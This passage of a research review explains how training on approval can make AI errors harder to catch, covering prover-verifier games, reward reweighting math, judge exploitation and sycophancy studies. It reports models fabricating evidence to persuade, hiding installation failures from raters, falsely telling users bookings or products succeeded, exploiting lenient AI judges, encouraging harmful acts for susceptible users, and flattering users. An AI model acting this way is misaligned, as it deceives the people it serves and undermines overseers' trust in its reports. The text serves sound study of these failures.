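Any other solution receives a fixed penalty of −1. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the provers' latest solutions, so it learns from the mistakes that the previous verifier missed. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

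The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and much more often correct. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put this tax at about 20 percentage points (60% accuracy for the helpful prover, 80% for the other model).

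The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound apart from a subtle flaw, and contractors judged them less accurately from round to round. The evidence for this decline is much weaker than the evidence about the helpful prover, because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may also have affected their judgments as the solutions changed.

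Training on an evaluator's approval does not always make outputs harder to judge. The helpful prover was rewarded partly for the verifier's approval, yet its solutions were easier to judge than those of the model trained only on correctness. This is probably because the helpful prover earned no reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding provers for the verifier's score alone. These provers learned to earn high scores with mostly wrong solutions, and the researchers ended a round once accuracy had dropped below 20%. Retraining the verifier made it harder to fool, but people's judgments did not improve significantly in the pilot study.

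### Separating the answer from the explanation

Some of the legibility tax may arise because the same text has to serve as both the model's working and the reader's explanation. Kim and Lee used a separate model for each. They trained a solver on correctness alone, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the solver's answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so the tax almost vanished. A single prover trained in the ordinary way reached only 22.3%.

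That last figure may exaggerate the benefit of separation. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could partly explain its poor performance. They also did not test the translations on human readers. This matters particularly for the 43% of problems that the solver got wrong, because a faithful translator keeps the wrong answer and may present it more clearly.

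In mathematics, a model can write proofs for a machine, rather than a person, to check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in Lean, so nobody had to follow the reasoning to know that it was valid. Such a checker prevents false positives from hidden gaps and false negatives from proofs that are too long or strange for a reader to follow. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the original problem, and they translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Most legal advice and medical reasoning has no formal version to check.

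### Competence or training method

One objection to the results of Kirchner and colleagues is that the unintelligible solutions are a side effect of the training method, not of competence. Training did not reward their model for clarity, so nothing stopped its style from becoming harder to follow. If another method can produce an equally competent model that readers can follow, then competence itself is not the cause.

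Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested such a method on competition mathematics. They made two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model and trained only one, the "senior". The senior and the frozen "junior" wrote each solution together, and a coin flip decided which one wrote each word. The only reward was for a correct final answer, so the senior had to write text that the junior could continue. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy alone with the same reward.

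The two trained models were about equally good at solving problems on their own. The researchers had each model alternate reasoning steps with the junior and measured how often at least one of four attempts succeeded. The model trained alone kept 94.3% of its solo score, and the tandem-trained model kept 99.8%. The junior was also better at predicting the tandem-trained model's words. So two models with similar capability and the same kind of reward can differ in how well a weaker partner can work with them. The difference is modest, and Jiao and colleagues note that a successful handoff does not prove that the junior understood the reasoning, since it might have corrected an error or solved part of the problem independently.

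*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) also supports the objection. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To test whether its written reasoning was complete, they removed the answer and asked another model to work it out from the reasoning, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

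Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, but it reliably rose on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. If competence itself made reasoning obscure, sufficiency should have fallen on those tasks. On many of the other tasks, the model could learn to answer without using its written reasoning, so training did little to keep that reasoning informative. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for informative reasoning, the reasoning became more informative without any loss of accuracy. A small amount of training on good examples beforehand also helped.

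Comparisons among existing models are less clear. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models. They showed two much weaker models increasingly long opening sections of each piece and recorded how often these models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh in how much its reasoning helped the weaker models. Across the 12 models, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with helpfulness (−0.39), and adjusting for length barely changed it.

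Kimi-K2-Thinking was one clear exception, since it was among the most accurate models and its reasoning helped the most. The 12 models also differed in much more than capability. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so their main measure cannot show whether a weaker judge would miss a stronger model's mistakes.

Some loss of legibility may also come with competence. Jiao and colleagues cite research suggesting that part of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the places where the trained model's word choices differ most from the original model's. They also mention that GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, plans its moves in puzzle games in its own algebraic shorthand. If such private notation helps a model think, banning it could make the model less accurate. A model that uses such notation could still write a separate explanation afterwards,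 as in Kim and Lee's experiment.

The evidence on style so far favors the objection. Small models can become better at mathematics and puzzles without becoming harder to follow, if their training encourages clarity. It remains unclear whether this holds for the strongest models on problems that people find hard. The loss of legibility in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment still counts as a capability effect of the training they used, since the reward was based on the gold label throughout. Raising capability by a different method might reduce legibility less.

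Clear writing does not help a judge who lacks the relevant knowledge. One question that Recchia and colleagues used was which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained in a few plain sentences that one version meant "cry" and the other "scream". A reader who knew no Lojban could follow the explanation but could not tell from it whether the translations were right.

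## How training on approval favors convincing mistakes

Kirchner and colleagues' model became hard to judge even though its reward didn't include any evaluator's approval. When a model is rewarded for approval, evaluators can make more errors even if the model gains no skill. Wrong answers that look right get more reward than ones that look wrong, so training makes them a larger share of the model's mistakes.

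### Reweighting a model's outputs

In RLHF, developers want a model that earns a high average reward without straying too far from the model they started with. The usual objective for a given question is:

average reward − (1/β) × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved from their starting values. The number β sets the optimization pressure, since a larger β makes straying cheaper. If training solved this problem exactly, the result would be:

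new probability of an output = old probability × exp(βr) / Z

Here r is the output's reward, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's outputs. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and its mistakes are of two kinds, plain and subtle. The reward for each kind of answer is the share of raters who approve it, and β is 3. (All these numbers are invented.)

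| | Correct | Plainly wrong | Subtly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Share before training | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| exp(3 × reward) | 11.0 | 1.35 | 8.17 |
| Share after training | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Before training, raters approve 4 of 40 plainly wrong answers and 7 of 10 subtly wrong ones, a false positive rate of 22% (11 of 50). After training, the model has improved and gives only 20 wrong answers, of which raters approve about 9, or 46%. Raters approve slightly fewer wrong answers in total, but a wrong answer is now about twice as likely to be approved.

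Rewarding correctness alone would not have had this effect. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, training reduces both kinds of mistake by the same factor, so four in five wrong answers are still plainly wrong and the false positive rate stays at 22%. With this reward, a β of about 1.4 is enough to reach the same 80% accuracy. The optimization effect at equal accuracy is therefore 24 percentage points.

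The outcome is worse on questions that the model never gets right. Suppose 80% of its answers to such a question are plainly wrong and 20% are subtly wrong. Training with the same rewards and pressure raises the subtly wrong share to 60%. Raters then approve 46 of every 100 answers, up from 22, even though every answer is still wrong. A correctness reward would leave this model unchanged, because every answer would earn zero.

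### Predicting which behaviors will spread

Shapira and colleagues use the reweighting formula to work out how training changes the frequency of any behavior, such as endorsing a user's false belief. Their main theorem is:

change in frequency = covariance(behavior, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's outputs. It is positive if outputs that show the behavior tend to have higher values of exp(βr) than the others. For a behavior that an output either shows or does not, the formula becomes:

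change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the behavior's starting frequency, M₁ is the average of exp(βr) over outputs that show it, and M₀ is the average over the rest. In the worked example, subtly wrong answers have a p of 0.1, an M₁ of 8.17 and an M₀ of 6.72, and Z is 6.87. The predicted change is 1.9 percentage points, which matches the rise from 10% to 12%.

When β is small, the change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the gap in mean reward. Light training therefore makes a behavior more common if outputs with it receive more reward on average than outputs without it, and less common if they receive less. In the example, subtly wrong answers receive 0.7 and all other answers average 0.49, so light training makes subtly wrong answers more common.

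Heavy training can reverse the trend, because the exponential gives more and more weight to the highest rewards. At a β of 10, correct answers have replaced most others, and the subtly wrong share is down to 7%. The false positive rate still rises, to 69%, because almost no plainly wrong answers are left. If raters instead gave subtly wrong answers a reward of 0.9, more than correct ones, heavy training would eventually reduce accuracy, and at a β of 30, four in five answers would be subtly wrong.

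Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection:

change in frequency = N × covariance(behavior, U^(N−1))

For each output, U is the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher. Only the ranking matters, so it makes no difference whether a subtly wrong answer scores slightly or far below a correct one. In the example, best-of-four selection gives 94% accuracy and a false positive rate of 45%. This formula describes the procedure exactly, unlike the one for RLHF.

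### How raters' bias enters the reward

Developers usually learn the reward from comparisons in which raters see two responses and pick the one they prefer. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that raters prefer one response to another equal the difference between the two responses' rewards.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to questions in which the user has signaled a false belief. They pair every response that endorses the belief with every response that corrects it, compute the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement in each pair, and average the results. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the gap in mean reward between endorsements and corrections, so light training increases sycophancy exactly when the average is positive. If the choices do not fit it, the conclusion still holds as long as the bias is large enough compared with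 the reward model's errors.

The learned reward can favor corrections even when evaluators prefer endorsements in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten endorsements beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsements then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so the learned reward favors corrections.

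Raters might prefer answers that endorse a user's false belief because those answers seem kinder, or because the raters hold the same belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters most when users rate answers to their own questions. They conjecture that training on ratings from other people would produce less sycophantic models, but they have not tested this.

Researchers tested how often existing reward models favor responses that agree with the user. They took factual questions and either added a misleading hint from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored them all with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The responses that went along with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of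 the questions.

These scores also predicted how selection would affect sycophancy. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N selection to a separate model's answers, sycophancy rose with N on questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before, although this compares only one pair of models.

The experiment is better evidence of the direction of change than of its cause. The researchers produced the two sets of responses with different instructions, one to support the user and one to be accurate, so the sets probably also differed in tone. Some reward models may have rewarded the encouraging tone rather than the agreement itself.

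Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop sycophancy from increasing, a penalty on every response that endorses a false belief. In the worked example, the same method would deduct about 0.065 from the reward for subtly wrong answers. Their share would stay at 10%, but the false positive rate would still reach 43% because training would continue to remove plainly wrong answers. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect the behavior. This may be feasible for agreement with false beliefs, but a reliable way to detect subtly wrong answers would make the raters largely unnecessary.

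### From selection to new strategies

The model in the worked example already gave subtly wrong answers before training, and training only changed how often it did so. Under the formula, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 3, no output can become more than about 20 times as likely, so a trick that the model uses once in a million answers would remain very rare.

Shapira and colleagues' formula assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, but actual reward models are trained on limited data and make errors of their own. Training can also only reward outputs that the model produces, so a flaw in the judge has no effect until the model happens to produce an output that triggers it.

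In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before each run, the researchers measured how often the starting model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They predicted that the model would first exploit the pattern with the highest product of these two rates.

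The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the prediction was right in all 12. A prediction based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been right in only 6. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later displaced the first one. So frequency mattered most early in training, and the judge's leniency mattered more later.

To get these results, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training data. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses fit any of the patterns, and three control runs of 300 steps led to no exploitation. Larger models or longer runs may find such flaws without planted data, but in this setup the model produced the patterns too rarely to exploit even a judge that was very easy to fool.

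All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, so an approved answer counts for more when the judge rejects most of the rest. An accepted trick therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. The simple formula uses one β for every question, so it leaves out this difference. If the same holds elsewhere, training exerts the most pressure on questions that the model usually gets wrong, where approval is most likely to go to a convincing mistake. Lyu and colleagues' runs also had no KL term, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to its starting point.

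Training can also go beyond selection. Each update changes parameters that the model uses for every question, so rewarding one answer also affects its answers to other questions. Once a partly successful trick becomes common, the model produces more variations on it, and training reinforces the ones that work best. After many rounds, the model may routinely use a strategy that it would almost never have used before training.

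*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The researchers used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey and had small language models, playing the prosecutor, argue for conviction from a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability over three turns, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

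Over 100 training steps, the average increase in an initially skeptical juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter prosecutor. Fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

The trained models also fabricated more when they played a seller showing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient, although they had received no training in either role. The reweighting formula cannot explain this because it treats each question separately, so training must have changed something more general in the models. But the starting models already fabricated about once per trial. The experiment therefore shows an existing strategy becoming more common and spreading to new settings, rather than the discovery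 of a new one.

The models did not always recognize their own fabrications, and they became worse at recognizing false claims about the evidence as training went on. Wei and colleagues then trained models to spot fabrications. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but still used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before. Penalizing those tactics directly more than halved their use but also made the models less persuasive.

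Selection and new strategies are both optimization effects under the definitions used here, but they call for different precautions. Developers can anticipate selection by sampling the starting model and checking which of its mistakes the judge accepts. That sample won't include strategies that emerge only during training.

### When tricks that work on a proxy also work on people

Tricks learned against a proxy reward mislead people only if people share the proxy's weaknesses. The theorem of Shapira and colleagues makes this condition precise. It applies to any property of an output, including whether a person would approve it, and it still holds for wrong outputs alone. People's false positive rate therefore rises exactly when, among the starting model's wrong outputs, people tend to approve the ones the proxy scores highly.

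Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are long and half are short. The proxy gives the long ones 0.9 and the short ones 0.3. With a β of 3, training raises the long share to 86%. What happens to people's errors depends on how they react to length:

| People approve of long / short wrong answers | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% | 40% | 54% |
| 40% / 40% | 40% | 40% |
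| 20% / 60% | 40% | 26% |

The proxy's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to which row applies. The two may agree mainly because both approve correct answers, even if they approve different wrong ones. Training on Wen and colleagues' programming proxy was likely to produce tricks that work on people, because both the proxy and the human evaluators left difficult inputs unchecked.

Many tricks work on some judges but not others. In Lyu and colleagues' study, one judge accepted a lone "{" as the solution to 63% of problems, while the model it was built from accepted it for only 13%. Another judge almost never accepted it, and presumably no person would.

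*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example in which the model was not trained. An automatic optimizer rewrote a system's instructions to improve its score from an AI judge. The judge gave great weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer had the system begin every explanation with meaningless boilerplate full of them, and the score rose. Measured agreement with people can also be misleading. The same judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 test projects that the developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54.

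Tricks that work on a weaker judge may also work less well on a stronger one. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge learned to write overlong replies, repeat earlier lines and needlessly reaffirm what the other speaker had said. All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Both judges were AI models, though, and some people may rate reassurance as highly as the small judge did.

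Tricks that fool a model judge are more likely to fool people too when they exploit the judge's situation rather than its quirks. A person who cannot see part of what happened, or who has to decide before the consequences are known, has the same problem as the judge.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

An AI system that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the user's sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze RLHF when raters see only part of what the system did. The raters have to guess the rest, and they judge each case by how good they expect it to be given what they saw.

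In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics package and can redirect error messages away from the log. A rater who reads a log with no mention of the package cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a hidden failure −6, and half of all attempts succeed. An assistant that shows its errors is worth 2.5 on average, and one that hides them is worth 2. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure rather than no attempt, the rater values an empty log at −1.2. The assistant that hides errors then seems to the rater to be worth 4.4, more than the 2.5 for the one that shows them, so training rewards hiding errors. With these invented values, training would stop rewarding it only if the rater were more than 83%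 sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. They define it by comparing the trained system with a truly optimal one. A system's overestimation error is the average amount by which raters overvalue what it did, counting cases they undervalue as zero. The trained system shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to raters than the optimal one and has a larger overestimation error.

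The other failure, overjustification, occurs when a system reduces the underestimation error while lowering the real value of its work. In a second example, the assistant's normal log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A distrustful rater assumes the assistant did nothing, so it learns in training to produce long logs that the user doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends each weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

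Their main theorem assumes that the raters' view of events contains no random element. If training on the raters' scores produces a system that is not truly optimal, and the optimal system would not have earned the highest scores, then the trained system must show at least one of the two failures. The proof uses the fact that a system's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The trained system has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal one, so this difference is larger for the trained system, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

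The result also applies when evaluators give yes-or-no verdicts on outputs that are either right or wrong. The overestimation error is then the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and the underestimation error is the share that are correct but rejected. If training on approval raises the approval rate without changing the system's accuracy, evaluators must be approving a larger share of the wrong outputs (a higher false positive rate), rejecting a smaller share of the correct ones (a lower false negative rate), or both.

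More ratings would not solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited number of them. Lang and colleagues instead tried learning the reward in a way that accounts for what the rater could not see. In four small simulations with an artificial rater, ordinary RLHF never led to the best behavior, but the modified method did in three. In the fourth, the rater's choices were not enough to determine the right reward. The method also requires knowing what raters believe about the things they cannot see, which would be hard to find out for real people.

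### Raters who judge before the consequences

Shoppers who rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation do not yet know whether they will like what they bought. Their rating depends on what they expect, and the chatbot's claims shape those expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied this problem with chatbots that advised customers on products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them.

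A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the ratings for training. When it rated conversations immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the real value of its purchases fell. One trained chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two sets were 8K, although neither was.

The researchers instead simulated the outcome before asking for a rating. The simulated customer made a choice, learned whether the product met the requirement and then judged the conversation. The chatbot gained nothing from false promises, because its claims did not affect how the product turned out. According to Liang and colleagues, this works even if the simulated outcomes contain mistakes, as long as those mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot said.

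They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Participants rated the conversation, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the conversation again and decided whether to return the product. They scored real value as −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

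| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, even though one led them to much worse decisions. That chatbot had learned its tricks by training against an AI judge as a proxy, and the tricks also worked on real people. Like the simulated customer, these people couldn't check the chatbot's claims before deciding.

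Both chatbots were trained on a form of approval, and the one whose judge knew the outcome gave much better advice. The comparison does not measure the optimization effect, because the study with people included neither the original model nor one trained on an oracle reward. The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, since a television either has 8K resolution or does not. The effects of medical or financial advice can take years to appear, and simulating them would be much less certain.

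## What sycophancy shows about training on approval

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. It is a convenient test case because researchers can change which answer would please the user without changing the question. They have found good evidence that people reward sycophancy with their approval, but also that models are sycophantic before anyone has rated their outputs.

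### One question asked twice

Suppose a researcher asks a model "What U.S. state produces the most peaches?", then asks again in a new conversation and adds "I think the answer is Georgia, but I'm really not sure." The correct answer is California, though many people would guess Georgia. If the model answers California 90 times out of 100 without the addition and 60 times with it, neither a difference in capability nor task difficulty can explain the 30-point drop, because the model and the question were the same both times. This is the paired-prompt method, one of several designs that can isolate a cause of error.

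A single pair shows that the model responds to the user's belief, but not which part of its training caused this. To identify the cause, researchers have to repeat the test on versions of the model trained differently. If the drop is 30 points after training on approval and 10 points after oracle training that leaves the model equally accurate, the approval signal accounts for 20 of the 30 points.

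Some of the drop may have nothing to do with the user. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate that B is correct, but it moved models toward B at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer was B. A user's opinion can also be real evidence, so an unsure model has some reason to give it weight.

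Counting changed answers can be misleading too. Yao and colleagues measured a model's lead, the natural logarithm of the probability of its own answer divided by that of the suggested one. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead, and the suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a user suggests Georgia to two models that both favor California. The first gives California 60% and Georgia 30%, a lead of 0.7, and a push of 1 changes its answer. The second gives them 96% and 2%, a lead of 3.9, and keeps its answer after a push of 2. The second model looks more resistant, although the user influenced it twice as much. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty.

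### What people and preference models reward

The founding study of sycophancy in widely used assistants is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback:

| What the user does | What the assistants did |
|---|---|
| Claims to like or dislike a text, or to have written it | Gave more positive feedback on texts the user liked or wrote, and more negative feedback on texts the user disliked |
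| Replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Changed their answers to between 32% (GPT-4) and 86% (Claude 1.3) of questions |
| Hesitantly suggests a wrong answer | Lost up to 27% in accuracy (LLaMA 2) |
| Credits a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the mistake, though they could name the right poet when asked |

In one conversation, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user doubted this, it apologized and changed its answer to India.

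These tests could not show that human feedback was responsible, because every assistant had been trained with it. Sharma and colleagues therefore analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's RLHF data, where people had chosen the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the paired responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model based on these comparisons correctly predicted people's choices for 71% of the pairs not used to fit it. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. People also favored truthful responses, other things being equal.

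Next, they optimized responses against the preference model (their term for a reward model) used to train Claude 2. When this model picked the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses deferred less often to suggested answers and repeated fewer misattributions of poems. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated misattributions both increased. Under Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem, sycophancy can rise or fall, depending on which of the starting model's responses score well.

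A fall in sycophancy does not show that the preference model is harmless, because a better reward might have reduced sycophancy further. Sharma and colleagues made a second version of the preference model by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversations it scored. Responses selected with this version were consistently less sycophantic than those selected with the original.

They also collected 266 misconceptions, including the one about Georgia's peaches, and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. The preference model compared a persuasive paragraph endorsing each misconception with a correction. It scored the endorsement above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but on the hardest level the endorsement still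 scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers who compared the endorsements with the explained corrections also usually chose the correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so a preference for hearing their own views confirmed cannot easily explain their mistakes.

To produce each endorsement, however, the researchers instructed a model to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 responses and kept the one that a preference model scored highest, so the endorsements were far from ordinary assistant output. The experiment therefore shows what a very persuasive model could get raters to accept, but not how often RLHF produces such a model. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. Any true ones would tend to be in the hardest levels, because Claude 2 would rate them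 as likely to be true, and raters would be correct to prefer the "sycophantic" response to them.

The last experiment used different rewards to select from the same deceptive model's responses. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses chosen by the Claude 2 preference model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an oracle that chose a truthful response whenever there was one. The model, the prompts and the number of responses were the same, so the 50-point gap comes from the selection signal. The gap resembles an optimization effect, but it measures how often the chosen response is false, not how often an evaluator approves a false one.

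### Sycophancy before preference training

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) had already looked for sycophancy in pretrained models. In the tests, a user gives a short biography and some opinions, then asks the model a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. According to Yao and colleagues, the large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it.

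Greater capability could also increase sycophancy without any training on approval, because a larger model may be better at working out what a user believes. Yao and colleagues report that Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in Google's pretrained PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters, and that it grew with model size. But in 2023 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

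Pretrained models could agree with users by imitating human writing, in which a person's biography is a good clue to the opinions that follow it. The models that Perez and colleagues tested predate the wide use of chatbots, so they are unlikely to have learned to agree from chatbots' replies.

Researchers can now trace sycophancy through training because some developers release a copy of their model after each stage. Yao and colleagues tested 13 such copies from five model families and found that pretrained models already deferred to claims in the question, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. The tendency to give up an answer when a user objected mostly appeared later in training. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models largely kept their correct answers, while most released models gave up more than half of the correct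 answers they had held least firmly.

Even this later behavior need not come from training on approval. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way most often after instruction tuning, and preference training then made them give way less often. In the OLMo 2 family, both stages made models give way more often.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, repeated Perez and colleagues' opinion tests on three families. The table shows how often each model sided with the user, where 50% would mean no leaning either way:

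| | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across these and two other sets of tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase in the table, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came from a final stage that Yang and colleagues describe as RLVR. If that stage rewarded only checkable answers, then training can sharply increase agreement with users without rewarding their approval.

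Preference training may still have contributed indirectly. Powerful models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the instruction-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy could have come from their preference training and been passed on by imitation. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that tracks sycophancy. In all three families' preference data, this pattern was stronger in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, so the data did favor sycophancy, even though training on it often made little difference to behavior.

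### Feedback from annotators and from users

Developers have traditionally paid annotators to rate responses, but they can also use ratings from users in ordinary conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

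OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automatic tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. Users' approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

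The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment would be that training on user ratings caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the user ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) why users' ratings may be easier to exploit than annotators' ratings. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its response, so it can only learn what pleases annotators on average. But a user's messages often reveal what that user believes and wants to hear.

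Annotators who rate their own conversations with a model are an exception, because they reveal things about themselves to it, as users do. Williams and colleagues give Anthropic's data collection as an example, and Sharma and colleagues drew their 15,000 comparisons from the same data. The raters were therefore probably often the users themselves, which may partly explain why agreement with the user predicted their choices. That would also fit Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture that ratings from people other than the user produce less sycophantic models.

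Williams and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the ratings of simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, but the model learned to recognize that 2% from their background information and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change, presumably because the tests did not contain the cues that set off the behavior.

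Having another model filter the training data helped in some settings but had side effects in others. When a ticket booking failed, the model learned to tell users it had gone through. With the filter, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. All these users were simulated, so the results show what such ratings can teach a model, not how real users rate.

Replacing human judges with AI judges does not remove the problem, because AI judges can be sycophantic too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses and then pressed them to change their choice. The median judge did so 91.4% of the time.

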